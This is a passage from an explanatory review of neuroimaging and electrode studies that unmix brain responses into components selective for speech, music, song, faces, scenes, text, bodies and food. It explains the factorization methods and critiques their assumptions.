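T is the duration of the sound, g is an unknown function that turns a feature's output into a firing rate, and zₖᵢ is the weight of feature k in voxel i. If two sounds have the same average aₖ for every feature, any voxel that fits this description must respond equally to both, whatever its weights, so nobody has to estimate them.

To make a matched sound, a program starts with ten seconds of noise and computes every feature for both the noise and the natural sound. For each feature, it replaces the smallest value in the noise with the smallest value in the natural sound, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on. If a feature takes the values 1, 2, 3 in the noise and 5, 1, 3 in the natural sound, the new values are 1, 3, 5. The feature now has the same set of values in both sounds, though in a different order in time, so the average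 of any function of those values is also the same. The program then turns the features back into a sound. Because the filters overlap, adjusting one feature changes others, so the program repeats the procedure 100 times. By the end, the average strengths of the features in the two sounds correlated almost perfectly (r² above 0.98). The matched versions of speech and music still sound unnatural, with no recognizable phonemes or melodies.

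Fifteen people took part, listening to 36 natural sounds and their matched versions. For each voxel, the researchers measured how much the two sets of responses differed:

error = mean[(x − y)²] / (mean[x²] + mean[y²] − 2 · mean[x] · mean[y])

Here x contains the responses to the natural sounds and y the responses to the matched ones. The error is 0 if the two sets of responses are identical and about 1 if they are unrelated. After correction for scanner noise, the error was close to 0 in much of primary auditory cortex, rose with distance from that region, and approached 1 in some distant voxels. It was larger outside primary cortex in both hemispheres of all eight people who were scanned enough to map individually. Sounds matched only in frequency content did not produce the same responses as natural sounds even in primary cortex, so neurons there are sensitive to modulation as well as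 frequency.

To see what this meant for the components, the researchers used data from eight listeners. Six had taken part in the 2015 study, and the other two had heard 30 of its sounds. For each person, the researchers found the combination of voxels that best reproduced the six known response profiles, then applied the same combination to the new scans. This method differs slightly from the formula above because it starts from the profiles instead of the weights, so it also works for people who were not in the original factorization.

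The errors for components 1 to 4 were 0.06, 0.12, 0.26 and 0.19. They were 0.45 for the speech component and 0.55 for the music component, mainly because both responded much more weakly to the matched sounds. An ideal component that responded equally to the ten pieces of music in the set, and to nothing else, would have an error of 0.55 if its response to the matched music fell by about 70%. The errors for speech and music were significantly higher than those for the other four components, except that the difference between speech and component 3, whose responses are the least reliable, was not significant (p = 0.076).

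These results rule out average frequency content and modulation, including the slow fluctuations that quilting had not ruled out, as a full explanation of either component. The conclusion probably doesn't depend on the exact filters, because the matched sounds still agreed fairly well with the natural ones when the researchers changed the filters' shapes or halved their bandwidths. A loss of pitch is also an unlikely explanation, because Component 4 again responded similarly to the natural and matched sounds.

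Modulation accounts for part of the selectivity. Component 6 responded less to matched music than to real music, but more to matched music than to other matched sounds (p < 0.001). The speech component showed the same pattern for speech. These populations seem to respond partly to the modulations typical of their category and partly to something more complex.

The experiment also shows a weakness in the earlier comparison of acoustic measures with category labels. The model's features predicted responses to natural sounds fairly well even outside primary cortex, although the matched sounds showed that those features were not the main cause of the responses there. Acoustic measures may therefore predict more of a component's response than those acoustics drive.

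Recognition or interest might also raise the response to natural music, since people can recognize a natural piece but not its matched version. This alternative is harder to exclude. A general loss of attention should have affected the other components too, but an effect limited to later stages of hearing would produce similar results.

### The same sounds in ferrets

Landemard, Bimbard and colleagues (2021), in *Distinct higher-order representations of natural sounds in human and ferret auditory cortex*, played the same natural and matched sounds to ferrets, along with some ferret calls. They measured the responses with functional ultrasound, which detects changes in blood flow at a finer resolution than fMRI, and found about eight components. As in humans, some components followed sound frequency. Another responded more to speech than to other sounds.

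Ferrets have no need to recognize German or English syllables, and this component responded about as strongly to matched speech as to real speech. It apparently detects frequencies and modulations that are common in speech. Researchers who tested only natural sounds might have given it the same name as human component 5. A response profile that strongly favors a category is therefore weak evidence that the neurons respond to the category itself. Matched sounds help test whether they respond to the category or to its common frequencies and modulations, which the profile alone cannot show.

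The error between responses to natural and matched sounds was low throughout the ferrets' auditory cortex. It rose noticeably outside primary cortex in all 12 people used for comparison, but not in the ferrets. Landemard and colleagues could use the ferret components to predict much of how the human components responded to synthetic sounds, but not the extra response to natural speech and music.

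Ferrets may not care about speech and music, so the researchers ran a second experiment that included 30 ferret calls. They again found only small, scattered differences between responses to the real calls and to their matched versions. One ferret moved more when it heard the real calls, so it could evidently tell them apart.

The human results are therefore unlikely to reflect a general response of mammalian auditory cortex to complex or important sounds. It remains unknown whether the human response evolved or comes from experience, because people and ferrets differ in both evolutionary history and experience. Ferret cortex may still process sound in successive stages. Earlier work had found slower responses outside its primary areas, and Landemard, Bimbard and Boubenec (2025) continue to study such a hierarchy using mixtures of sounds in *Hierarchical encoding of natural sound mixtures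 in ferret auditory cortex*.

### Listeners with and without musical training

To study the effect of musical experience, Boebinger and colleagues scanned ten people with extensive musical training and ten with almost none as they listened to 192 natural sounds, then decomposed the responses with the 2015 method. They found the music component in both groups and no major differences between the groups.

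In the replication, the researchers derived a music component again from new people, whereas the quilting and matching experiments took the six components as given. The music component was therefore not a peculiarity of the first ten brains. The replication is less informative about the algorithm, because the same assumptions could have distorted both music components in the same way.

The study shows that people can develop a music-selective response without musical training. Training may still affect the response, since the study had ten people in each group and could easily have missed a moderate difference.

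Boebinger and colleagues found that the music component also responded to rhythms with little melody, so melody is not necessary, even though wind chimes and a ringtone produced strong responses in the 2015 study. The component also responded to relatively unfamiliar genres, so it probably does not depend on recognizing a known tune or style. Rhythm, melody and harmony might each drive it, or it might contain several smaller populations that fMRI cannot separate. In the McGovern Institute's *music in the brain* (2015), the original researchers described plans to look for such subpopulations.

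According to Medical Xpress' *Study finds brain regions respond to familiar and unfamiliar music* (2021), the researchers concluded that "passive exposure to music is sufficient for the development of music selectivity". The data fit this conclusion but do not establish that exposure plays any role, since even untrained adults have heard music all their lives. The researchers leave open whether the selectivity is present from birth. *Spontaneous emergence of rudimentary music detectors in deep neural networks* cites reports that infants can perceive a melody as the same when its pitch or tempo changes, but this is at most a hint, because it does not show that infants have the music component.

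### Evidence from other methods

*Discerning the functional networks behind processing of music and speech*, an fMRI study of 16 musicians and 17 non-musicians, supports the location of the music component. It found that the planum polare and planum temporale were particularly sensitive to the temporal structure and acoustics of music. These areas lie in front of and behind primary auditory cortex, where component 6 has its largest weights. But the study also found music-sensitive areas in the frontal lobe, which the 2015 factorization did not include. McDermott warned at the time against calling the component "the seat of music in the brain", because so much of the brain lay outside the analysis.

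*Speech and music recruit frequency-specific distributed and overlapping cortical networks* reached a less favourable conclusion. The researchers recorded from electrodes inside patients' brains while the patients listened to a story or instrumental music. They found that speech and music mostly relied on shared neural resources, and that no anatomical region as a whole was selective for either. They found selectivity only in distributed networks, at particular frequencies of brain activity.

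Much of this is compatible with the components. Four of the six respond substantially to both speech and music, so much of auditory cortex should too, and averaging over a whole region dilutes selectivity even more than averaging over a voxel. But the study also found mostly shared responses at individual electrodes, where dilution should be less of a problem. This suggests that strongly selective populations, if they exist, make up a small part of the cortex that responds to speech and music.

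## A song component from electrodes on the brain's surface

The electrode study that found mostly shared responses compared one story with one piece of instrumental music. In 2022 Norman-Haignere and colleagues published an electrode study that used far more varied sounds, the same 165 they had used with fMRI. They again found selective responses to speech and music, along with a component that responded almost only to music with singing.

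### What the electrodes record

Electrocorticography (ECoG) records voltages from electrodes on the surface of the brain. Surgeons implant the electrodes in some people with epilepsy for several days, to find where the seizures start and which nearby tissue to spare during surgery. Some of these patients agree to take part in experiments during that time. According to MIT News' *Singing in the brain*, the researchers needed several years to collect data from 15 such patients.

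The researchers measured broadband gamma activity, the strength of voltage fluctuations between 70 and 140 cycles per second. *Speech and music recruit frequency-specific distributed and overlapping cortical networks* describes the strength of such high-frequency activity as a good proxy for nearby spiking. This measure also shows how a response changes during a two-second sound, whereas fMRI gives roughly one number per sound.

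The main weakness is limited electrode coverage. Most patients had electrodes over only one hemisphere, usually 6 mm apart, and one patient contributed 70 of the 272 electrodes in the analysis. Few electrodes reached the upper surface of the temporal lobe, which lies inside a fold and shows the clearest music selectivity in fMRI.

ECoG is therefore a partly independent check on the fMRI components. The signal, people and algorithm were all different, so a quirk of blood flow or of the 2015 algorithm should not recur in the ECoG results. But both studies used the same sounds and modeled each measurement as a weighted sum of a few shared responses, so a problem with the sounds or the model could affect both.

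The patients heard the sounds in three to seven runs and pressed a button when one repeated. Norman-Haignere and colleagues kept electrodes whose responses in odd and even runs correlated above 0.2. They took 25 measurements per second for three seconds from the start of each sound, for a total of 12,375 per electrode across all sounds.

### A sparse and smooth model

In 2015 the researchers had over 11,000 voxels, enough to use the shape of the weight distributions. The 272 electrodes gave them too few weights for this but much longer responses, so they made most of their assumptions about the responses instead. They first checked the responses and found that activity almost never fell below its level in silence. Each electrode responded strongly only a small fraction of the time, and its activity changed smoothly, more slowly in some electrodes than in others.

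The model approximates the time course of electrode i as a weighted sum of K component time courses:

eᵢ(t) ≈ Σₖ wᵢₖ rₖ(t)

Each component time course is in turn a series of activations, blurred in time by a smoothing kernel:

rₖ(t) = Σ_τ aₖ(τ) hₖ(t − τ)

Here aₖ(τ) is the activation of component k at time τ, and hₖ is the kernel, which describes how the response to a single activation rises and falls. For example, if the kernel is 1 followed by 0.5, an activation of 2 produces a response of 2, then 1. The program learns a separate kernel for each component, and each kernel has a single peak of fixed height. All weights and activations must be non-negative.

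The program then minimizes this cost:

(1/IT) Σᵢ Σₜ (eᵢ(t) − Σₖ wᵢₖ rₖ(t))² + (λ/KT) Σₖ Σₜ aₖ(t)

I is the number of electrodes and T is the number of time points. The first term is the average squared error. The second is an L1 penalty, which adds up the activations and so favors solutions in which most are zero. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts. The researchers also fixed the total of the weights, because otherwise the program could shrink the activations and enlarge the weights to compensate, which would reduce the penalty without changing the error.

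A penalty like this can single out one solution when non-negativity allows several. In the earlier example of music and pitch neurons, three pairs of profiles fitted the voxels perfectly. Suppose we ignore the smoothing, fix the total weight at 3, and scale each pair to make its penalty as small as possible. The summed responses are then 2.96 for the true profiles, 3.50 for the diluted pair and 3.52 for the pair with the imaginary speech population, so the penalty favors the true profiles. But if the patch had only two voxels, with music shares of 0.5 and 0.8, the totals would be 2.70 for the true pair and 2.53 for the pair with the speech population, so the penalty would favor the wrong pair.

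The program can also get stuck in a solution that is only locally optimal, so the researchers ran it 1,000 times from random starting points and compared the best solution with the next 99. For every component, the median correlation between the matching responses was above 0.93.

### Choosing the number of components

To test the model on unseen data, Norman-Haignere and colleagues divided the table of responses into cells, each holding one electrode's response to one sound. They fitted the model to a random 80% of the cells and predicted the other 20%. They could not leave out a whole sound, because the model cannot predict a component's response to a sound it was never fitted to. When only single cells are missing, the model can estimate an electrode's weights from its responses to other sounds, and the components' responses to the sound in the missing cell from other electrodes. They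 also fitted and tested the model on different runs, so that noise shared between electrodes could not improve the predictions.

Adding components improved the model's predictions up to about 15 components. The model also predicted better than both plain non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) and versions that applied sparsity or smoothness penalties directly to the responses (p < 0.001).

The researchers focused on 10 of the 15 components. Plain NMF also produced these 10, with correlations above 0.84 for both responses and weights, and they changed little in a model with 20 components. Of the other five, four differed more between the two methods, and one drew much of its weight from a single patient. A model with only 10 components still included a song component, so the finding does not depend on choosing 15.

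Six of the 10 components mostly followed acoustic properties. Some responded to low frequencies, high frequencies or pitch, and these broadly match fMRI components. Another responded to the end of a sound, a pattern that could not be detected from a single number per sound.

### The speech and music components

Two components responded almost only to speech. They responded about equally to English and to foreign languages, and hardly at all to laughter, crying or other vocal sounds. They were active at different moments within an utterance, perhaps because one responds to low-frequency voiced sounds and the other to high-frequency sounds such as "s". Their time-averaged responses had a correlation of 0.91, so they would be very hard to tell apart with fMRI.

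The music component responded strongly to both instrumental and sung music, but it had an intermediate response to speech and other vocal sounds. Norman-Haignere and colleagues suspect that the algorithm did not fully separate music from speech because few electrodes covered the area where music selectivity is strongest. The component is therefore weaker evidence for the 2015 result than it might seem. Category labels predicted its response better than acoustic measures did, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.10), whereas it was for the speech and song components.

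The component took 708 milliseconds to reach half its maximum response, compared with 71 to 124 milliseconds for most of the acoustic components. Neurons that respond to melody or rhythm might well need this long, because both are patterns of sound over time.

### Why a mixture cannot explain the song component

The song component responded strongly to all 11 pieces of sung music and little or not at all to everything else. Singing contains both words and music, so one might suspect that the component simply adds speech and music responses together. The researchers tested this by asking whether

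response to sung music > response to speech + response to instrumental music

For speech, they used the larger of the responses to English and foreign speech. They had also moved a cymbal crash, a drum roll and some horror film effects out of the instrumental category. These sounds have little musical structure and would have lowered the instrumental average, making the test easier to pass. The song component passed clearly (p < 0.001).

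To see why a mixture should fail, suppose that speech neurons respond 1 to speech, 0.6 to sung music and 0 to instrumental music, while music neurons respond 0 to speech and 1 to both kinds of music. If an electrode picks up speech neurons with weight p and music neurons with weight q, its response to sung music is 0.6p + q. Its responses to speech and instrumental music add up to p + q, which is at least as large for any non-negative weights. Adding neurons that respond only to singing raises the response to sung music without changing that sum.

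The argument assumes that speech neurons don't respond more to singing than to speech, and that music neurons don't respond more to singing than to instruments. Music neurons that responded at 0.5 to instrumental music and 1 to sung music, for example, would pass the test without being specific to song. But such neurons can't account for the song component, because it barely responds to instrumental music.

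A neuron could become song-selective by receiving both vocal and musical input and responding only when both are present. Norman-Haignere and colleagues propose a similar mechanism, a nonlinear combination of features such as melody and vocal resonances. The component's largest weights lay outside primary auditory cortex, and its response took 298 milliseconds to reach half its maximum, which would leave time for earlier processing stages to supply these features.

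### Checks on the song component

The song component also appeared in plain NMF, so it does not depend on the L1 penalty or the smoothing kernels. The researchers then searched for a song response without factorization. They used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large weights, to look for a combination of electrodes that responded 1 to sung music and 0 to all other sounds. The combination came close to this pattern on sounds left out of the fit. The regression used category labels, so it isn't a discovery method, but its success was not guaranteed, since the same procedure failed to produce a song response from standard acoustic measures or from the 2015 fMRI components. A similar search for music gave a component with no response to speech, which supports the suspicion that the original music component responded to speech because the factorization had not fully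 separated the two responses.

Individual electrodes provide evidence that doesn't depend on unmixing. The researchers used two runs to pick selective electrodes and measured their responses in the remaining runs. They found 173 speech-selective electrodes in 14 patients, 11 music-selective electrodes in four patients and 7 song-selective electrodes in three. Every music and song electrode showed the same selectivity in the remaining runs (p < 0.05 for each). Some of the most music-selective electrodes were on a dense grid with contacts only 1 mm wide. This fits the explanation that dilution hides music selectivity in fMRI, and is probably the study's best evidence for the 2015 music component.

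The song electrodes were less selective than the song component. The decomposition may have removed other responses mixed into these electrodes, or it may have exaggerated the selectivity. The researchers removed all seven song electrodes and ran both analyses again. Each produced a nearly identical song component, so weaker traces of song selectivity must exist in many other electrodes.

The researchers also tested new sounds, holding the electrode weights fixed as in the fMRI experiments. Ten patients heard 36 natural four-second sounds and synthetic versions with matched modulation. The song component responded to natural singing and almost not at all to speech, instrumental music or the synthetic versions of the songs, so frequency and modulation cannot explain its response. However, only two of the natural sounds contained singing. The researchers got a significant result (p < 0.01)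 by cutting these two into 14 half-second segments, but segments of the same song are not independent, so the p value makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

### Mapping the component with fMRI

Electrodes leave large gaps in any map of the cortex, so the researchers filled them in with fMRI data from 30 other people who had heard the same sounds, ten from the 2015 study and 20 from the study of musical training. They averaged each ECoG component's response over time, which left 165 numbers, one for each sound. They then used linear regression to estimate how much each component contributed to each voxel.

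The fMRI and electrode maps of the same component agreed about as well as the patchy electrode data allowed, and much better than maps of different components did (p < 0.001). The song component's weights were highest in the middle and front of the superior temporal gyrus, close to the areas selective for speech and music. The weights did not differ significantly between hemispheres.

This map would mean little unless voxels carried some song selectivity, so the researchers tried to predict the song component from the voxels. The predicted response to sung music was weak but larger than the sum of the responses to speech and instrumental music (p < 0.05), an effect the six fMRI components had not captured. Conversely, the ECoG components predicted more than 95% of the explainable variance in the fMRI speech and music components. The 2015 music component may therefore have blended two neural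 populations, one that responds to music in general and one that responds to song. Norman-Haignere told MIT News that the two are too close together for fMRI to separate.

### Objections to song selectivity

There were only seven song electrodes, in three patients. When the researchers left out each patient in turn, they recovered the song component every time, with a correlation above 0.9 to the original. When they left out all three patients with song electrodes, which removed 122 of the 272 electrodes, the regression still found a song response but the hypothesis-free decomposition did not. They attribute this to the difficulty of unmixing so little data. That is plausible, since the remaining data still contained a song response, but it means that finding the component without labels depended on those three patients.

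These patients probably stood out because of their electrode coverage. All three had more sound-responsive electrodes than nearly everyone else, and none had unusual musical training, with one reporting no training at all. But the reported significance of the song test comes from resampling the sounds, not the patients, so it is more informative about whether the result would hold for other songs than for other people.

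A harder problem is that every piece of sung music had instrumental backing, so the component may respond to singing itself or only to voices and instruments together. Testing unaccompanied singing, and speech over instrumental music, would help distinguish these possibilities. "Song component" fairly describes what drove the response in this set of sounds, but the term "singing neurons" goes beyond what the experiment tested. Popularity is a less likely explanation, since online listeners rated the instrumental and sung pieces similarly for familiarity, musicality and liking.

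Some researchers prefer an acoustic explanation of how the brain separates speech from song. *Spectro-temporal acoustical markers differentiate speech from song across cultures* reports that modulation patterns are enough to distinguish the two across many languages and musical traditions. On this view, left auditory cortex has finer resolution in time and right auditory cortex has finer resolution in frequency, so speech and song engage different tissue without any neurons dedicated to either. This could explain much of the difference between the hemispheres, but it doesn't explain the song component well. That component showed no significant preference for a hemisphere and did not respond to synthetic songs with song-like modulation, though the synthetic-song result again rests on two songs.

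*Speech and music recruit frequency-specific distributed and overlapping cortical networks* argues that the short clips used in such studies may not engage normal musical processing, because musical phrases last much longer than linguistic ones, and that gamma activity leaves out the slower rhythms that connect distant regions. In that study, 18 patients listened to ten minutes each of speech and instrumental music. Among the recording sites with a significant high-frequency response, 74–86% showed no significant difference between the two, and 6–12% responded to only one. When the researchers counted a site as selective only if it showed no response to the other category in any frequency band, about 2% of all sites were selective for speech and a similar share for music.

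The 2022 study used short clips, which is a good reason to doubt that it captured everything music does in the brain. Clip length is a less convincing explanation of the song component, because the sung and instrumental clips were equally short. The low percentages don't rule out a few music electrodes, and the study that reported them included no singing, so it could not test song selectivity.

### Later recordings of music and speech

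Later intracranial work has not settled the matter. *Music can be reconstructed from human auditory cortex activity* used a single rock song, Pink Floyd's "Another Brick in the Wall, Part 1", and found 347 "song-responsive" electrodes out of 2,379. An electrode counted as song-responsive if the song's changing frequency content predicted its activity, whether or not it preferred singing, so many of these electrodes might have responded just as well to speech. They were slightly more common in the right hemisphere (16.4% of electrodes, compared with 13.5% in the left, p = 0.045).

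*Anatomically distinct cortical tracking of music and speech* looked for sites where activity follows the rise and fall of a sound's loudness. Speech and music shared some sites around auditory cortex but also had separate sites elsewhere. Slow activity in the inferior frontal gyrus tracked speech but not music, while fast activity in parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex tracked music but not speech. This is evidence for some separation between speech and music beyond the temporal lobe, but tracking loudness is different from responding selectively to a category.

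*Neural integration of musical and lyrical emotion* builds on the song result, citing it together with fMRI adaptation experiments, which suggest that auditory cortex represents lyrics and melody in partly separate but interacting ways. A neuron would need this kind of interaction to respond to words and melody together but to neither alone.

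## Face, place, body, word and food components from thousands of photographs

Kanwisher worried that researchers had found face and place regions only because they went looking for them. Some years before the sound study, she and her collaborators tried to settle this by analyzing visual cortex without category labels. The analyses recovered selectivity for faces, places and bodies. But because they sorted voxels into groups instead of unmixing them, they could not have separated two neural populations that share the same voxels.

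### Sorting voxels by response profile

In *Discovering Structure in the Space of fMRI Selectivity Profiles*, Lashkari, Vul and colleagues (2010) showed people blocks of images from eight categories and grouped voxels that responded similarly across the stimuli. Profiles selective for faces, places and bodies were among the five most consistent across people. The researchers had split each category into separate sets of images and did not give the algorithm information about which sets belonged together. Each of the three profiles was still high for every set from its preferred category. But each block contained only one category, so the researchers had still decided in advance how to group the images.

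In *Data-driven functional clustering reveals dominance of face, place, and body selectivity*, Vul, Lashkari and colleagues (2012) presented images individually instead of in blocks. Eleven people saw 69 images of animals, bodies, cars, faces, scenes, shoes, tools, trees and vases, each for 1.5 seconds. Each image drifted slightly left or right, and viewers pressed a button to report the direction. The researchers estimated a separate response to every image, so the data contained no category labels.

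Each voxel then had a list of 69 responses. The researchers divided each list by its length, because the overall strength of a voxel's signal depends partly on irrelevant things such as nearby blood vessels. This turns each voxel into a point on a sphere, and voxels with similar preferences lie close together. They modeled the points as K clouds:

P(s) = Σₖ qₖ Z(λ) exp(λ s·mₖ)

Here s is a voxel's rescaled profile and mₖ is the centre of cloud k. The dot product s·mₖ is largest when the two match. The parameter λ sets how tight the clouds are, qₖ is the share of voxels in cloud k, and Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to one. The program estimates how likely each voxel is to belong to each cloud, moves the centres to fit, and repeats until they stop moving.

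The researchers set K to 10, then tested which of the ten profiles were more than noise. They repeated the clustering in each person separately, paired each person's profiles with the group's, and averaged the correlations. Because they paired the profiles that matched best, even random profiles would score above zero. The researchers therefore compared the scores with those from shuffled data, in which each person's responses kept their structure but the image labels no longer matched between people.

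Seven profiles were more consistent than those from shuffled data (p < 0.001 for each). The three most consistent preferred bodies, faces and scenes. Three others closely resembled profiles from occipital cortex, so they probably reflect basic visual properties. The seventh was high for bodies and animals but low for faces and trees, and the researchers could not interpret it. The body, face and scene voxels lay in the regions that localizer studies had already found, although the algorithm had no information about location.

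Vul and colleagues estimate that their data could distinguish about 10¹⁹ different profiles over 69 images, so it is striking that the three most consistent ones matched categories already in the literature. They ranked the profiles by consistency rather than by how much cortex each one describes. Based on the average group sizes they report, the body, face and scene groups together held about 19% of the clustered voxels. None of the nine categories was food or words, so the study could not have found selectivity for either.

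### Why sorting cannot separate overlapping populations

The program gives each voxel a probability of belonging to each cloud. These probabilities express only uncertainty about which single cloud the voxel belongs to, so the model cannot represent a voxel that contains two populations.

Suppose we measure responses to faces, food and chairs. Face neurons respond (1, 0, 0) and food neurons respond (0, 1, 0). A voxel with equal numbers of both responds (0.5, 0.5, 0), which becomes (0.71, 0.71, 0) after rescaling. If many voxels have this mixture, they form their own cloud, with an equal preference for faces and food that no neuron has. If only a few do, they join the face or food cloud and shift its centre. If food neurons never make up most of a voxel, there may be no food cloud.

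A factorization can instead describe the mixed voxel as half of one profile plus half of the other. Clustering cannot show whether the puzzling profile for bodies and animals is a mixture of this kind that recurs in many voxels or belongs to a real neural population.

### The Natural Scenes Dataset

Vul and colleagues wanted to repeat their analysis with many more images, chosen without a hypothesis in mind. The Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), which other researchers collected and made public, comes close to this. Eight people each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 color photographs from Microsoft's Common Objects in Context (COCO) collection over 30 to 40 sessions in a 7-tesla scanner. Each photograph appeared for three seconds, followed by a one-second gap. Viewers kept their eyes on the center and reported whether they had seen the photograph before.

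The voxels were 1.8 mm on a side. At the cortical density Logothetis gives, each would hold roughly 120,000 to 175,000 neurons, still enough for different populations to mix within a single voxel.

Khosla and colleagues used only photographs that a person had seen three times, and averaged the three responses. This left 10,000 photographs for each of four people and 5,445 for each of the others. Most of the photographs were different for each person, but the first four people had 1,000 in common, and all eight had 515 of these in common. (One figure caption in the paper swaps the two numbers. Its methods section gives 1,000 for the first four, as do Khosla, Ratan Murty and colleagues (2022), in *A Highly Selective Neural Response to Food in Human Visual Cortex*, a short conference version of the work.)

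Khosla and colleagues analyzed a large part of the ventral visual pathway, about 6,500 to 9,600 voxels per person, and factorized each person's responses separately. The sound study's method required everyone to have the same response profiles, but this one allowed the profiles to differ entirely from person to person, so any agreement between people is a finding.

### Why they replaced ICA

Khosla and colleagues first tried the ICA method from the sound study. It produced components with a mix of positive and negative responses and weights. The overall sign of an ICA component is arbitrary, but flipping it did not make these components mostly positive. A component that is high for faces and negative for scenes, for example, might summarize the data well but would be hard to interpret as a population of neurons, because neurons in this pathway usually respond to an image by becoming more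 active, and a voxel cannot contain a negative share of a population.

They also expected neural populations in visual cortex to overlap, which can violate ICA's assumption that the weights are independent. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) requires only that its values be non-negative.

The ban on negative values can still leave many solutions, as it did for the music and pitch neurons, so another criterion is needed to choose among them. The Bayesian version of NMF uses assumptions about how large the profiles and weights are likely to be.

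### What a response of zero means

Before applying NMF, Khosla and colleagues z-scored each voxel's responses within each session, because the scanner's signal drifts between sessions. This meant subtracting the voxel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. About half of the resulting values are negative, but NMF requires nonnegative input, so they subtracted each voxel's lowest response to any photograph from all of that voxel's responses.

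After this shift, zero means the voxel's weakest response in the set, not the absence of a response. Suppose one voxel responds 0, 0.5 and 1 to a chair, a face and a pizza, and another responds 2, 2.5 and 3. Z-scoring turns both sets of responses into −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and the shift then turns them into 0, 1.22 and 2.45. The two voxels now look identical, although the first does not respond to the chair at all and the second responds to it two-thirds as strongly as to the pizza.

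The component profiles have the same ambiguity. A food component with values near zero for chairs may reflect neurons that do not respond to chairs, or neurons that respond to chairs less than to anything else. We can still measure how well the profile correlates with the amount of food in the pictures, because adding a constant to the profile does not change the correlation. But we cannot use the profile to conclude that the neurons respond, for instance, five times as strongly to food as to chairs.

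The shift also weakens one of the reasons for using NMF. Khosla and colleagues rule out negative responses because neurons usually respond above their resting level, but the zero in their data is not the resting level. After such a shift, any set of responses would be non-negative. Ruling out negative weights keeps more of its biological meaning, since a voxel cannot contain a negative amount of any neural population.

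### Bayesian non-negative matrix factorization

For each person, the model is

D = RW + E

where D holds the shifted responses, R and W are the response profiles and voxel weights as before, and E is noise. The model treats each entry of E as a random draw from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ².

It also treats each entry of R and W as a draw from an exponential distribution. For the response of component k to photograph s, this prior is

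p(Rₛₖ) = ρ exp(−ρ Rₛₖ) for Rₛₖ ≥ 0

with zero probability for negative values. Small values are the most likely, and large ones become steadily less so. The number ρ sets how quickly the probability falls, and W has a prior of the same form.

The exponential distribution is a special case of the Gamma distribution, so this model treats the weights much as the second algorithm in the sound study did. The main difference is that Khosla and colleagues also put a prior on the response profiles. As with the Gamma model, the inferred weights can still be correlated.

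No formula gives the best R and W directly, so the program estimates them by sampling. It holds every number fixed except one, works out how probable each possible value of that number is, draws a value at random from those probabilities, and moves on to the next number. Say the number is x, the response of one component to one photograph. Let dᵥ be the part of voxel v's response that the other components leave unexplained, and wᵥ the component's weight in that voxel. The probability of x is then proportional to

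exp(−Σᵥ (dᵥ − x wᵥ)² / 2σ² − ρx) for x ≥ 0

This is a Gaussian curve cut off at zero. Before the cut, its peak is at

(Σᵥ dᵥwᵥ − ρσ²) / Σᵥ wᵥ²

If ρ were zero, this would be the ordinary least-squares estimate. The prior lowers the estimate, and lowers it more when the data are noisier. For example, if Σᵥ dᵥwᵥ is 2, Σᵥ wᵥ² is 4, and ρ and σ² are both 1, the peak is at 0.25 instead of 0.5. The program cycles through all the entries of R and W and the noise variance many times, and its draws gather around values that are probable given the data.

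The prior acts much like the L1 penalty in the study of song, because the logarithm of an exponential prior is a penalty on the sum of the entries. The prior can therefore favor the wrong solution in the same way.

### Consensus over 50 runs

The result of a run depends partly on its random starting point, so Khosla and colleagues ran the program 50 times for each person, with 20 components per run, which gave 1,000 response profiles. They discarded profiles that had no close match in other runs, sorted the rest into 20 clusters, and took the median profile of each cluster. To get each cluster's voxel weights, they found the component in each run that best matched its median profile, scaled that component's weights to add up to one, and averaged the scaled weights across runs.

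Clustering is used again here, but it groups components from different runs rather than voxels, so a voxel can still contain several populations. The procedure removes components that appear only by chance, but not errors that the model produces in every run.

They chose the number of components with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = p ln n − 2 ln L

Here p is the number of fitted values, n is the number of data points and L is the probability of the data under the fitted model. Adding a component improves the fit and raises L, but it also increases p, which raises the first term. For someone with 10,000 photographs and 8,000 voxels, each added component increases p by 18,000. The BIC was lowest at between 15 and 20 components in every person, and Khosla and colleagues used 20 for everyone. In the sound study, the number of components was instead chosen by testing on left-out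 data. The exact number probably matters less here, because they later set aside most of the 20.

### Matching components across people

Each person's components come in no particular order, so the researchers had to match them across people. They used the photographs that everyone in a group of four had seen. They took one component from each person, calculated the correlation between each of the six pairs of response profiles, and averaged the six correlations. They call this average the inter-subject consistency.

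With 20 components for each of four people, there are 20⁴, or 160,000, ways to choose one component per person. The researchers found the combination with the highest consistency, removed its four components, and searched the remaining 19⁴ combinations for the next. They continued until the consistency fell sharply, and studied only the five combinations with an average consistency of at least 0.5.

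Picking the best of 160,000 combinations inflates the score somewhat, but unrelated profiles would rarely have a correlation near 0.5 over hundreds of photographs, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the five components. The cutoff is more arbitrary. About 15 components per person fell below it, and these could be noise, responses peculiar to one person, or shared responses that the method recovered less cleanly.

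Requiring consistency between people could also exclude a population that everyone has. If the population responds to things that people see very differently, such as familiar places, its profiles might differ from person to person. The five components are the most widely shared responses to these photographs, but not necessarily the most important responses in the pathway.

### The five components

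Four of the five components matched known kinds of category selectivity, judging by the photographs that evoked the highest responses. The table lists the components from most to least consistent.

| Component | Strongest responses | Where the weights concentrate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scenes | Parahippocampal place area |
| 2 | Faces | Fusiform face area and other face-selective sites in the temporal lobe |
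| 3 | Food | Patches on either side of the fusiform face area |
| 4 | Text, including strings of symbols | Visual word form area |
| 5 | Bodies and body parts | Extrastriate body area and parts of the fusiform face area |

In MIT News' *These neurons have food on the brain*, Khosla says the food component puzzled the researchers because food is "not a visually homogenous category", and apples, corn and pasta look nothing alike. Pizza slices and other prepared foods dominated the photographs with the strongest responses, but broccoli, carrots and bananas also produced strong responses. In some people the response to processed food was slightly higher.

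To check the components' names, the researchers asked online workers to rate how prominent each category was in each shared photograph, from 0 to 9. Five people rated each photograph for each category. The ratings for faces, text, bodies and food correlated strongly with the responses of the matching components.

The workers were unsure what to rate for scenes, because nearly every photograph shows some kind of scene. The researchers instead asked two experts on scene-selective cortex, who had no other part in the study, to predict how strongly each photograph would drive that cortex. Component 1's response agreed well with their predictions. This supports the match between component 1 and the known scene regions, but it is a less independent test of what the component responds to, because the experts were predicting a brain response rather than describing a picture.

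Ratings were available only for the shared photographs, so for the full sets the researchers used COCO's labels, which mark whether a picture contains food. The correlation between these labels and the food component ranged from 0.44 to 0.63 across the eight people. Most of the food-labeled pictures with the lowest responses were mislabeled or contained food that was hard to notice, so the component's true correlation with food is probably higher.

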